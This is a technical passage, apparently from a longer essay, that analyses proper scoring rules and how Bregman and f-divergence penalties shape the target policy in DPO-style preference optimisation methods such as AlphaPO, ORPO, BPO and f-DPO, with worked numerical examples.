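The last precursor that Zhou and colleagues discuss is Dawid (2007), *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, which they describe as assuming differentiability and a single loss function for all outcomes. They describe Bernardo's theorem as also needing a single function, along with smoothness and positive probability for every outcome. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) instead credits both Bernardo and Dawid with uniqueness among all scores that depend on the outcome and its probability, which allows a different function for each outcome.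 *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) attributes to Bernardo a formula with a separate constant for each outcome, and states that it requires more than two outcomes. If those accounts are right, the recent proof is new mainly because it does not require smoothness.

*Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) describes other losses that become possible when a score may use more than the probability of the outcome itself. For continuous quantities, the best-known example is Hyvärinen's score, which depends on how steeply the logarithm of the density rises or falls around the observed value. A forecaster can compute it without knowing the constant that makes the density integrate to one. On a discrete set, the counterpart also uses the probabilities of designated neighbours of the outcome. To apply such a score to text, someone would have to decide which responses count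 as neighbours and then compute their probabilities for every comparison.

### Two separable losses that fail

*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) repeats the long-standing complaint that the logarithm is unbounded and too sensitive to small changes in the predicted distribution. The square and the power are two natural candidates for a less sensitive function that keeps the loss separable, but they fail in different ways.

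With the square loss (1 − q_i)² and the true distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), if probabilities could be negative, the expected loss would be lowest where p_i(1 − q_i) is the same for all three outcomes, which gives snow a probability of −1/3. When probabilities must be non-negative, the minimum is at (2/3, 1/3, 0), which rules out snow even though it falls one day in ten. The expected loss there is 0.300, against 0.324 for the honest forecast. Moving a small amount of probability back to snow would lower the expected loss at a rate of 0.2, but taking it from dry weather or rain would raise the loss at a rate of 0.4.

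The loss can also remove outcomes whose true chance is above 10%. If dry weather is twice as likely as rain, the best forecast gives snow no probability whenever its true chance is below about 18%. The loss can remove more of the distribution when there are many outcomes. Suppose that the most likely response has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. However long the list, the minimum puts 2/3 on the first response, 1/3 on the second and nothing on the rest, which together account for a quarter of the true distribution. Language models spread much of their probability over long tails of this kind. The ordinary Brier score avoids this problem because it also penalises the squared probabilities of the outcomes that did not occur, but this extra penalty makes it non-separable.

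The power loss, (q_i^(−α) − 1)/α, approaches the log loss as α approaches zero. Its expected value is lowest where p_i · q_i^(−α−1) is the same for every outcome, so the best forecast is

q_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+α)).

For α = 1 this is proportional to the square root of the true probability. The table shows the result for several values of α, again with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| α | Loss when outcome i occurs | Best forecast (dry, rain, snow) |
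|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 − q_i | (1, 0, 0) |
| −0.5 | 2(1 − √q_i) | (0.783, 0.196, 0.022) |
| 0, as a limit | −log q_i | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) |
| 1 | 1/q_i − 1 | (0.473, 0.334, 0.193) |
| 3 | (1/q_i³ − 1)/3 | (0.403, 0.339, 0.258) |

Positive values of α flatten the distribution and negative values sharpen it. At α = −1 the loss is half the absolute loss, which rewards false certainty. Temperature distorts a language model's distribution in the same way. Sampling at temperature T raises probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them, so the best forecast for α = 1 is the true distribution at temperature 2. The power loss is improper even with only two outcomes, unlike the square loss. If the true chances are 80% and 20%, the best forecast for α = 1 is two thirds and one third.

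AlphaPO builds its implicit reward from this kind of power. Zhou and colleagues print the loss with its sign reversed in their table of variants. This must be a mistake, because a forecaster would then incur a higher loss for giving the actual outcome a higher probability.

As long as α is above −1, anyone who knows α can undo the power loss's distortion by raising each forecast probability to the power 1 + α and rescaling. The square loss's distortion cannot be undone, because the loss gives the same forecast, (2/3, 1/3, 0), for both (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.66, 0.33, 0.01).

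### When the distortion is useful

A proper loss recovers the distribution that generated the data. If the data are corrupted, that is the wrong distribution. In *Being Properly Improper*, Sypherd, Nock and Sankar (2021) call the corrupted probabilities "twisted" and define a loss as *twist-proper* if it can recover the clean probabilities from twisted ones. They show that an extended version of the α-loss is twist-proper. The original α-loss is the power loss above, with its α equal to 1/(1 + α) in the notation used here.

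Suppose annotators compare pairs of responses, and a software fault flips 20% of their answers at random. For one pair, people prefer the first response 90% of the time, so the recorded rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. For another pair, the true rate is 70% and the recorded rate is 62%. With unlimited data, a proper loss converges on the recorded rates. The power loss with α = −0.5 squares the recorded odds and gives 89% and 73%, which are much closer to the true rates.

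The repair is approximate. Recovering 90% from 74% requires raising the odds to the power 2.10, but recovering 70% from 62% requires 1.73, so no single α corrects both pairs. Choosing α also requires knowing roughly how bad the corruption is. Applied to clean data, the same loss would turn 90% into 99% and 70% into 84%. In experiments with PILBoost, their boosting algorithm based on the twist-proper α-loss, Sypherd and colleagues found that it outperformed the log loss on several kinds of twisted data.

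This defence of improper losses applies to the pairwise loss because noisy human choices enter the objective there. It is much weaker for an improper divergence, which involves no annotators. A designer might still want to flatten or sharpen a policy for other reasons, such as variety, but should argue for the resulting target directly.

### Another route to the logarithm

A different uniqueness result also singles out the logarithm, and readers can easily mistake it for support of the KL penalty. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) sets the goal of *preference matching*, which means that a language model should produce responses in the proportions in which people prefer them. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among more than two options, people choose each response with probability proportional to exp(r), so this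 is the target distribution for the language model.

Suppose that training maximises the average of r(x, y) + R(π(y|x)), where R is a smooth function of the probability of the sampled response. Which R puts the optimum at the preference distribution, whatever the rewards? The Lagrange condition is

r(x, y_i) + R(π_i) + π_i · R′(π_i) = λ for every i.

At the desired policy, r(x, y_i) equals log π_i plus a shared constant. So the function log z + R(z) + z · R′(z) must take the same value at all the response probabilities. With three or more responses, one can again hold one probability still and vary the others, which shows that the function is constant. Since R(z) + z · R′(z) is the derivative of z · R(z), integrating gives

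R(z) = −log z + C₁ + C₂/z.

The two extra terms have no effect. The average of C₂/z under the policy is C₂ times the number of responses, for every policy that gives them all positive probability. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's Shannon entropy. Uniqueness again fails when there are only two responses, for the same reason as before.

The argument is similar to the proof about proper losses, but its regulariser contains no reference policy. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, preference matching gives (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), whereas the KL target with β = 1 was (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). The two targets are the same for all rewards only if the reference policy is uniform and β equals 1.

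The paper treats the gap as a bias of standard RLHF and calls its extreme form *preference collapse*. Suppose people prefer one response to another by 60% to 40%, odds of 1.5, and the reference policy gives the two equal probability. With β = 0.1, the KL target raises these odds to the tenth power, or about 58, so the less popular response receives 1.7% of the probability instead of 40%.

This is a bias only if the policy should mirror the distribution of human preferences. RLHF with a KL penalty has a different aim, and DPO with the logistic loss still infers the 60–40 split correctly from the log ratios. Mirroring human preferences is appealing for questions on which people reasonably disagree, but not for a factual question that 40% of annotators get wrong.

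Doing without a reference policy also causes a problem when the outcomes are texts. Suppose that one good response has a reward of 10 and a million nonsensical strings each have a reward of 0. People would choose the good response over any one of them more than 99.99% of the time. But exp(10) is only about 22,000, so exact preference matching would produce the good response about 2% of the time and nonsense otherwise. Under the KL penalty, a reference policy that gives the nonsensical strings almost no probability prevents this. The preference-matching paper develops a conditional version of its method for language models.

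## Proper alternatives to KL that still compare only two responses

The uniqueness theorem is about the loss on a single outcome, but DPO uses only the difference between the implicit rewards of two responses. Any term that both rewards share cancels, as log Z(x) did in the original derivation. A proper loss can therefore depend on the probability of every possible response and still make two responses easy to compare, as long as the part that is hard to compute is the same for both.

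### How the expensive part cancels

Suppose the penalty is a Bregman divergence with generator φ, and let g_i(π) be the slope of φ with respect to the probability of response i. With these slopes in place of −ℓ_i, the earlier formula for the implicit reward becomes

r(x, y_i) = λ + β · [g_i(π) − g_i(π_ref)].

Zhou and colleagues also cover responses to which the target gives no probability. They add a non-negative correction to the reward of such a response and treat people's choices as depending on the sum. In the earlier example with the squared distance and β = 0.5, response A had a reward of 0 and would need a correction of 0.75. But annotators' choices depend on the uncorrected reward, so although the correction makes the equation hold, it doesn't help training recover the target. What follows assumes an interior solution.

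Now take a generator that is a sum of terms with one probability each, φ(p) = Σ_i u(p_i), where u is a strictly convex function of a single number. Its slope for response i is u′(p_i). Writing π_i for π(y_i|x), the reward gap between two responses is

r(x, y_i) − r(x, y_j) = β · [u′(π_i) − u′(π_ref,i)] − β · [u′(π_j) − u′(π_ref,j)].

This takes four probabilities, just like DPO. To find the proper loss behind it, one can put φ into the earlier recipe that builds a loss from a convex function:

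ℓ_i(q) = −u′(q_i) + Σ_j [q_j · u′(q_j) − u(q_j)].

This formula follows from direct calculation and is not a theorem of Zhou and colleagues. The sum runs over every possible response, so the loss is generally not separable and the uniqueness theorem does not exclude it. But the sum is the same for every response, so it cancels when one response's loss is subtracted from another's.

The three-response example shows the cancellation numerically. The reference policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the penalty is the squared distance. This time β = 5, which gives an interior target of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

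| Response | Brier score of reference | Brier score of target | 5 × reduction in score | 10 × (target − reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.54 | −0.8 | −1 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.2 | 1 |

The fourth column is computed from the full Brier score, which includes the squared probabilities of all the responses, while each entry in the last column is computed from only one response's probabilities. The entries in the last column are all 0.2 lower than those in the fourth, so both columns give reward gaps of exactly 1.

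Other choices of u work in the same way:

| u(p) | Slope u′(p) | Shared part of the loss | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| p log p | log p + 1 | 1 | KL |
| p² | 2p | Σ q_j² | squared distance |
| −log p | −1/p | Σ (log q_j − 1) | Itakura–Saito |
| p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) | log[p/(1 − p)] | −Σ log(1 − q_j) | sum of two-outcome KLs |

All four losses are strictly proper, but only the KL loss is separable, because only its shared part is constant. The uniqueness theorem is easy to prove for this family. With three or more outcomes, the shared part can be constant only if q · u′(q) − u(q) is a straight line in q. Its slope, q · u″(q), must then equal a constant K, and integrating gives u′(q) = K · log q plus a constant, which is the KL case. However, a pairwise method only needs the shared part to cancel, so it can also use losses whose shared part is not constant.

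Sums of this kind, in which u may differ between responses, are also the only smooth generators that give each response a reward depending only on its own probability. If the generator's slopes for any two responses differ by a function of one probability minus a function of the other, the generator changes exactly as such a sum does, so the generator and the sum can differ only by a constant. The spherical loss, whose generator is ‖p‖, is outside this family, and comparing two responses with it still requires computing a norm over all responses.

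### The claim in the 2025 preprint

In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues say that KL is the only proper choice for which the reward depends on the probability of only one response. Taken literally, this property does not hold even for KL, because DPO's reward also includes β log Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over every response. If we can ignore this term because all responses share it, we can also ignore the shared terms for the other divergences in the table.

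This can be derived from Part II of Theorem 21 in the preprint, where the loss for outcome i is U(q) + u_i(q) and U is the same for all outcomes. The theorem requires −U(q) − Σ q_i · u_i(q) to be convex, with slopes −u_i(q). Setting u_i(q) = −u′(q_i) and U(q) = Σ [q_j · u′(q_j) − u(q_j)] turns the convex function into Σ u(q_i) and meets the condition. The theorem does not limit how much computation U(q) takes. The conference version of the theorem includes only the uniqueness part.

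The overstatement seems to come from how the paper picks the slopes of φ. Because probabilities add up to one, adding the same amount to every slope changes nothing, so a generator has many equally valid lists of slopes. Zhou and colleagues correctly note that the slopes can be −ℓ_i, but −ℓ_i includes the shared part. Using u′(q_i) instead gives the same reward gaps without the sum.

They give a milder practical warning that replacing KL "without care" can make the reward depend on many probabilities, as happens with the spherical loss.

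### Summing yes-or-no losses

For designers who want to leave KL, Zhou and colleagues offer a construction, Lemma 5.2 in the conference version. Instead of one forecast over dry weather, rain and snow, think of three yes-or-no forecasts: whether it will be dry, whether it will rain and whether it will snow. Score each with a proper loss for two outcomes and add up the scores. If a(q) is the loss when an event with predicted probability q happens, and b(q) is the loss when it does not, the total is

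ℓ_i(q) = a(q_i) + Σ_{j≠i} b(q_j).

The proof takes each event separately. Event i happens with probability p_i, so the expected total loss is Σ_i [p_i · a(q_i) + (1 − p_i) · b(q_i)]. Each bracket is the expected loss of one yes-or-no forecast, which is lowest at q_i = p_i. The honest forecast minimises every bracket at once, so no other forecast can do better, and any other forecast does worse if the two-outcome loss is strictly proper.

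The total does involve every response. Zhou and colleagues say that it keeps the computational advantage of a separable loss, and point to the lowest expected loss, which is a sum of terms with one probability each. Rearranging the loss shows what happens in a comparison:

ℓ_i(q) = [a(q_i) − b(q_i)] + Σ_j b(q_j).

The last sum now includes outcome i, so it is the same for every outcome and cancels. With the log loss and the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), for example, the loss is −log 0.6 − log 0.7 − log 0.9 = 0.973 on a dry day and 2.226 on a rainy day. The difference of 1.253 depends only on the forecasts for dry weather and rain, because it equals the difference between their log-odds, 0.405 and −0.847.

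The construction turns out to cover every generator of the form Σ u(p_i). Theorem C in the appendix of the conference version builds a strictly proper two-outcome loss from any strictly convex u:

a(q) = −u(q) − (1 − q) · u′(q), b(q) = −u(q) + q · u′(q).

Here a(q) − b(q) = −u′(q), and substituting both functions into the lemma gives, term for term, the loss calculated from the generator. So the lemma describes the same family of losses, and a designer can start from a two-outcome loss or from a convex function, whichever is easier to check.

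### ORPO's log-odds

Zhou and colleagues cite odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) as a method that already uses this design. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, write its objective, which training maximises, as

log π(y_w|x) + η · log σ( log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l) ),

where odds(y) = π(y|x)/(1 − π(y|x)) and η is a weight. The log-odds is the slope in the last row of the table of generators. ORPO has no reference policy, which amounts to using a uniform one, since u′(π_ref) is then the same for every response and cancels.

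With a uniform reference and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, ORPO's preference term alone recovers about (0.142, 0.309, 0.549), the distribution in which the log-odds of successive responses differ by one. The KL target with β = 1 is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). The two distributions differ because each is the optimum of a different penalised objective.

The other term, log π(y_w|x), is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. It is a log loss and therefore proper, but its minimum is the distribution of chosen responses in the data, which depends on which pairs the developer collected. If every pair occurs equally often, that distribution is (0.129, 0.333, 0.537), close to the preference term's target. If 90% of the comparisons are between A and B and each of the other pairs makes up 5%, it is (0.248, 0.671, 0.081). Minimising ORPO's full objective then gives a compromise between two targets, even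 though each term is proper.

### AlphaPO

The theorem led Zhou and colleagues to name two methods that risk breaking properness, AlphaPO and the learned objectives of Alfano and colleagues. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, were trying to control *likelihood displacement*, in which training lowers the probability of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one, and probability flows to other responses. They start from SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference policy whose implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and bend the logarithm with a parameter α:

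r_α(x, y) = β · [1 − π(y|x)^(−α/|y|)]/α,

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. As α approaches zero, this becomes SimPO's reward. The loss on a comparison is −log σ(r_α(x, y_w) − r_α(x, y_l) − γ), where γ is a fixed margin. The margin belongs to the pairwise loss and does not affect what follows.

Without the length, the reward is β · (1 − π^(−α))/α. If this is read as −β times a separable loss, that loss is the power loss, (q_i^(−α) − 1)/α, which is improper except in the limit as α approaches zero. Zhou and colleagues presumably read it this way, since their table lists the power among the losses. The expression they print, (1 − p^(−β))/β with β in place of α, has the wrong sign, since it tends to +log p rather than −log p as β approaches zero. They probably copied AlphaPO's reward into the column of losses without adding the minus sign.

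One can equally take the reward to be β times the slope of a generator, with u′(p) = (1 − p^(−α))/α. Then u″(p) = p^(−α−1), which is positive for every α, so u is strictly convex. By the formula above, the corresponding loss is strictly proper:

ℓ_i(q) = (q_i^(−α) − 1)/α + Σ_j q_j^(1−α)/(1 − α).

At α = −1 the loss is half the Brier score plus a constant, and as α approaches 0 it tends to the log loss. At α = 1 it is the Itakura–Saito loss from the table, and the shared part becomes Σ log q_j, apart from a constant.

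The weather forecast shows how much the shared part matters. With true chances of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and α = 1, the separable power loss has an expected value of 2.000 for the honest forecast and 1.685 for the flattened forecast (0.473, 0.334, 0.193), so minimising it favours the flattened one. The shared part is −4.017 for the honest forecast and −3.490 for the flattened one. Adding it brings the totals to −2.017 for the honest forecast and −1.805 for the flattened one, so the honest forecast now has the lower expected loss.

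Only reward differences enter AlphaPO's loss, so training never evaluates the shared part and minimises the same objective whether the underlying loss is proper or improper. When a method uses the divergence only through a pairwise difference, it seems more sensible to ask whether *some* proper loss produces that difference. By that test, the power reward passes at every α and the warning is too pessimistic.

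Passing the test does not guarantee an interior target, meaning one that gives every response positive probability. The target is interior for α ≥ 0, because the slope falls without limit as a probability approaches zero. For negative α the slope levels off at 1/α, and the target can give some responses zero probability. At α = −1, all implicit rewards lie between −β and 0, so no policy can represent a reward gap larger than β. Gupta and colleagues present the lack of restrictions on α as an advantage over an earlier method, which limits α to between 0 and 1 so that the normalising constant cancels. The constant does cancel for every α here, but negative values still need caution.

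### Learned mirror maps

Alfano and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a Bregman divergence and let a computer search for the generator. In optimisation, a generator used in this way is called a *mirror map*. Theirs are sums of integrals, φ(π) = Σ_y ∫ s(t) dt with the integral running from 1 to π(y|x), where s is an increasing function. The slope for each response is then s(π(y|x)), and the implicit reward is

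r(x, y) = β · s(π(y|x)) − β · s(π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt.

This is the reward gap derived above, with s in place of u′, so the cancellation was published before the recent revival of the uniqueness theorem. The paper does not present the cancellation as a fact about proper losses.

Any strictly increasing s, used as the slope of a generator, makes the generator strictly convex and the resulting loss strictly proper, whereas −s used directly as a separable loss is improper unless s is a logarithm. The search keeps s increasing by representing it as a small neural network with 126 hidden units, whose weights cannot be negative and whose building blocks are all increasing functions, including powers, the exponential and the logarithm. Zhou and colleagues remark that convexity is easier to check than properness when part of a loss has to be learned. This architecture guarantees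 convexity, though not strict convexity if s has flat stretches.

The theorem behind the implicit reward also requires s to fall without limit as the probability approaches zero. The proof uses this to show that every target probability is positive, since each is the inverse of s applied to r/β + s(π_ref) − λ/β, and that inverse takes only positive values. The squared distance, with s(t) = 2t, does not meet the requirement, and in the earlier example it gave response A zero probability. For the learned functions, Alfano and colleagues add a multiple of the log-odds to the network's output, mainly so that the search can find ORPO. A positive multiple also ensures that s falls without limit near zero, but the search may set the multiple to zero.

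There is one place where the uniqueness theorem does apply to their work. A one-step version of the method drops the reference policy and maximises

ψ(π(y_w|x)) + η · g( s(π(y_w|x)) − s(π(y_l|x)) ),

where the search may learn all three increasing functions ψ, g and s. With the logarithm for ψ, the log-odds for s and log σ for g, this is ORPO. The function ψ scores a chosen response by its own probability, with no second response to subtract, so nothing cancels and −ψ is a separable loss in the full sense. Any ψ other than a logarithm would distort the distribution that the fine-tuning term imitates. In all their experiments, Alfano and colleagues report, the search rediscovered the standard logarithmic term.

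*Meta-Learning Objectives* focuses on preference data. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) applies learned mirror maps and a hand-designed divergence called ProbL2 to reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning and code. It perturbs the mirror map's parameters in pairs of opposite random directions to find ones that perform well on average over related tasks. Such methods do not depend on the cancellation, because reinforcement learning has an explicit reward to maximise.

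### Responses with a probability of e^−100

The examples so far have three responses, none with a very small probability. A language model gives a particular hundred-token response a probability of perhaps e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44. With probabilities this small, most of the alternatives stop working even though they are proper.

For the squared distance, the implicit reward is 2β · (π − π_ref). With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of a response at e^−100 raises its implicit reward by only about 7 × 10^−45. The predicted chance of choosing it over any similarly improbable response stays at 50% to more than forty decimal places, and the gradient is just as small. Raising β to about 10^43 would make the reward usefully sensitive for this response, but far too sensitive for more probable ones. A 1% change in the probability of a response at e^−90 would shift its reward by about 220.

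A useful measure is π · u″(π), the change in the implicit reward, in units of β, per unit change in log π.

| Slope | At π = e^−50 | At π = e^−100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2p (squared distance) | 4 × 10^−22 | 7 × 10^−44 |
| power, α = −0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| log p (KL) | 1 | 1 |
| log-odds | 1 | 1 |
| power, α = 0.01 | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| power, α = 0.1 | 148 | 22,026 |
| −1/p (Itakura–Saito) | 5 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^43 |

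Only the logarithm gives the same value at every probability. The log-odds matches it because 1 − π is practically 1, so when ORPO's preference term is computed from whole-response probabilities, it is DPO's with a uniform reference and β = 1. Even a power of 0.1 gives a 100-token response about 150 times the weight of a 50-token one, if both average one unit of log-probability per token.

The target of the squared distance also barely depends on the reference policy when every reference probability is tiny. It then gives a response a probability of roughly (r − λ)/(2β) if that is positive and zero otherwise, so every response with a reward more than about 2β below the best gets zero probability. The penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point, but this target divides the probability among the few responses with the highest rewards.

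Another problem with a learned function is that nobody has checked it at such values. Alfano and colleagues found their objectives using a simulated walking robot, with inputs between −14 and −8 on a logarithmic scale. They report that the functions have a less regular shape outside that range.

### Dividing by length

AlphaPO avoids the problem by normalising for length. It applies the power to π^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, which is e^−1 ≈ 0.37 for a response of a hundred tokens with probability e^−100. At that value, changing α noticeably alters the shape of the reward without making it vanish or explode. Gupta and colleagues say that combining the power with length normalisation is the critical factor in their method. They credit ORPO with introducing the average log-probability. Using this average makes the log-odds differ substantially from the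 logarithm, since log(0.37/0.63) is −0.54 and log 0.37 is −1.

But these means are not probabilities of responses. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each time choosing between two equally likely words. Each of its four possible responses has probability 1/4 but a normalised value of 1/2, so the normalised values add up to 2. Zhou and colleagues derive the geometric mean from KL and a harmonic mean from the Itakura–Saito divergence, and show that such means always lie between 0 and 1, but the means need not add up to 1. The theorem about separable losses and the formula for the shared part both concern distributions that do add up to 1, so neither account of AlphaPO strictly holds for the normalised values themselves.

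The account in terms of slopes can be repaired by going back to the probability of the whole response. The length of a response is fixed, so each response can have its own function u_y, with slope

u_y′(π) = [1 − π^(−α/|y|)]/α.

This still increases with π, so each u_y is strictly convex, and their sum generates a strictly proper loss for genuine distributions over responses. AlphaPO has no reference policy, so the penalty is β times the generator itself. This is again a calculation that Gupta and colleagues do not rely on.

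The repair shows what length normalisation does to the target. In the limit α = 0, which is SimPO without its margin, the target satisfies

log π(y|x)/|y| = (r(x, y) − λ)/β.

Under length normalisation, two responses with equal rewards get the same average log-probability per token. If a 100-token response has probability e^−100, a 200-token response with the same reward has probability e^−200. Under a KL penalty with a uniform reference, the two would be equally probable. Length normalisation thus replaces the objective with one that makes longer responses less probable at equal reward. Developers may well prefer this, but they should not expect it to recover the KL target.

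### Bregman ratio matching

A Bregman divergence can also enter the objective through the pairwise loss, and then the target need not change. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) introduce Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), which keeps DPO's log ratios and applies the divergence to the odds in a comparison.

For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, let R_data be the true odds that people prefer y_l to y_w. The policy's odds are R = e^(−v), where v is DPO's implicit reward for y_w minus its implicit reward for y_l. If people prefer y_w 73.1% of the time, R_data is 0.269/0.731 = 0.368, and the policy matches it at v = 1. BPO minimises the Bregman divergence between R_data and R for some strictly convex function h.

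Nobody observes R_data, but it enters the part of the divergence that depends on the policy only as a multiplier of h′(R). How often a response wins, times the odds against it, is how often it loses. The troublesome term therefore equals an average over the comparisons that went the other way, in which the policy's odds are 1/R. This leaves a loss that one can compute from each recorded choice:

R · h′(R) − h(R) − h′(1/R).

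One choice of h gives log(1 + R), which is DPO's loss. Two others, taken from older methods for estimating probability ratios, give R + log R and, up to a constant, R² − 2/R.

Kim and colleagues prove that for every valid h the minimum lies at the policy that DPO recovers, given a flexible enough model. A calculation for one pair shows why. If the first response wins with probability p, the slope of the expected loss in R is

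[p − (1 − p)/R] · [R · h″(R) + h″(1/R)/R²].

The second factor is always positive, so the slope is zero only at R = (1 − p)/p, the true odds. Every h therefore gives a strictly proper composite loss, with the sigmoid turning gaps into probabilities, and the target is the KL target. The paper's comparison table marks f-DPO, which changes the divergence in the penalty, as failing to preserve the optimal policy. That is true only if the KL target is the one to preserve, and f-DPO has a different objective.

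The choice of h affects how strongly each comparison pushes on the gap v. Under DPO, one recorded win pushes the gap wider with strength R/(1 + R), which is 0.269 at v = 1 and 0.007 at v = 5. Under R² − 2/R the strength is 2(R² + 1/R), which is 5.7 at v = 1 and 297 at v = 5. With unlimited data, the defeats push back equally hard and the two losses have the same minimiser. If the data contain only one judgement for each pair, no defeat pushes back, and the loss R² − 2/R is unbounded below. Kim and colleagues propose a family called the scaled Basu's power divergence, for which the strength is (R^(λ+1) + R^(−λ))/s. The shape parameter λ is above −1 and unrelated to the multiplier in the reward formula, and s sets the overall scale. For positive λ the strength still grows as the gap widens, while for λ between −1 and 0 it shrinks, as it does under DPO.

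Kim and colleagues add that their losses also work with other DPO variants that take the form of a logistic regression. The gap v could therefore be computed using any of the slopes u′ above. With unlimited data, the combined method would then recover the target of the generator u instead of KL's target, as long as the target for u is interior.

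## Replacing KL with an f-divergence

The Bregman penalties of the last section apply a function to the trained policy's probabilities and the same function to the reference policy's, then subtract. An *f-divergence* depends instead on the ratio of the two, u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It applies a function f to the ratio of each response and averages the results under the reference policy:

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · f(u(y)).

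By convention, f is convex and f(1) = 0, so the divergence is never negative and is zero when the two policies agree. KL belongs to both families. For long texts, the ratio is much easier to handle than the probability. If training raises a response's probability from e^−100 to e^−98, the probability is still negligible, but the ratio is e², or about 7.4.

In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) derived a DPO-style loss for a range of these divergences and called the method f-DPO. They were worried that the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), makes a model's answers less varied. They call this penalty *reverse KL*. *Forward KL* swaps the two policies, giving KL(π_ref ‖ π). The table lists the divergences they consider, with the slope f′ of each function.

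| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) | f′(u) as u → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | −∞ |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log[(u + 1)/2] | log[2u/(1 + u)] | −∞ |
| Alpha, 0 < α < 1 | [u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α]/[α(α − 1)] | (1 − u^(−α))/α | −∞ |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | −2 |
| Total variation | ½ · abs(u − 1) | −½ below 1, ½ above 1 | −½ |

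AlphaPO uses the same function as the slope of the alpha divergence, but applies it to the probability instead of the ratio. The property in the last column determines whether a DPO-style loss always leads to the target.

### How f-DPO gets its loss

The designer wants the policy that maximises E[r(x, y)] − β · D_f(π ‖ π_ref). The probabilities must add up to one, and none may be negative. Each constraint brings a multiplier, λ for the sum and μ(y) ≥ 0 for the sign of each probability. When π(y|x) changes, the term π_ref · f(π/π_ref) changes at the rate f′(u), because the reference probability cancels. At the optimum, therefore,

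r(x, y) = λ + β · f′(u(y)) − μ(y).

In a comparison λ cancels, as log Z(x) did in DPO. The multiplier μ(y) can differ between responses, so it does not cancel, and nobody can compute it from the two policies. It is zero, though, wherever the optimal policy gives a response positive probability, since a constraint that does not bind has no price. If every response has positive probability, all the multipliers vanish and the implicit reward is β · f′(u). Putting it into the logistic loss gives f-DPO:

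−log σ( β · f′(u(y_w)) − β · f′(u(y_l)) ).

It takes four probabilities, like DPO's loss, and reduces to DPO's when f is u log u.

Whether the optimum can contain a zero depends on f′ near zero. Suppose a policy gives response i no probability, and consider moving a sliver of probability to it from a response j that has some. Per unit of probability moved, the objective changes by

[r_i − β · f′(0)] − [r_j − β · f′(u_j)].

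If f′ falls to minus infinity at zero, this rate is infinite and positive, however bad response i is. The move therefore always increases the objective at first, so no optimal policy gives any response zero probability. Wang and colleagues require that f′ be invertible and that zero lie outside its domain, and they assume that the reference policy gives every response some probability. The chi-squared and total variation divergences do not meet the requirement on f′.

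The invertibility condition separately ensures that the reward gaps determine the policy. Suppose f′ is strictly increasing and two policies imply the same reward gap for every pair of responses. Then f′(u) must differ between the two policies by the same constant for every response. If that constant were not zero, every ratio would be higher under one policy than under the other, and their probabilities could not both sum to one. The policies must therefore be equal. So with an interior target, a strictly increasing f′ and comparisons that link all the responses, the logistic loss is lowest only at the target of the designer's own objective. This holds even though f-divergences other than KL are generally not regrets of proper losses, a difference from KL that matters when training is repeated.

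In deriving this result, Wang and colleagues give a solution that divides by a normalising constant, π\* = π_ref · (f′)^(−1)(r/β)/Z, which is correct only for KL. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning, gives the correct general form, which subtracts the normaliser from the reward before applying (f′)^(−1). The two forms are equivalent only when (f′)^(−1) is an exponential. Adding a constant to every reward should not change the solution, but for forward KL the printed formula gives (0.323, 0.290, 0.387) if the three rewards in the running example are −3, −2 and −1, and (0.385, 0.308, 0.308) if they are −4, −3 and −2. The error does not affect f-DPO, because the proof of its loss uses the subtracted form.

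### Same preferences, different targets

In the running example, responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. For forward KL with β = 1, the optimality condition gives each response the probability π_ref/(λ − r), and these probabilities add up to one at λ ≈ 2.353. The target policy is therefore (0.212, 0.222, 0.566). Its ratios u to the reference probabilities are 0.425, 0.739 and 2.830, so the values of −1/u are −2.353, −1.353 and −0.353. Successive values differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do, so the policy implies that people choose B over A 73.1% of the time, which is the true rate.

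DPO's target was (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). Applying DPO's log ratios to the forward-KL policy gives a gap of 0.553 between B and A and a predicted rate of 63%. The policy still encodes the preferences correctly, but through a different formula, so the loss has to use the formula that matches the penalty.

| Penalty | Target at β = 1 | Probability of A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 5 × 10^−9 |
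| Alpha, α = 0.5 | (0.195, 0.248, 0.556) | 0.005 |
| Forward KL | (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) | 0.025 |
| Jensen–Shannon | (0.061, 0.126, 0.813) | 9 × 10^−10 |
| Chi-squared | (0.325, 0.345, 0.330) | 0 |

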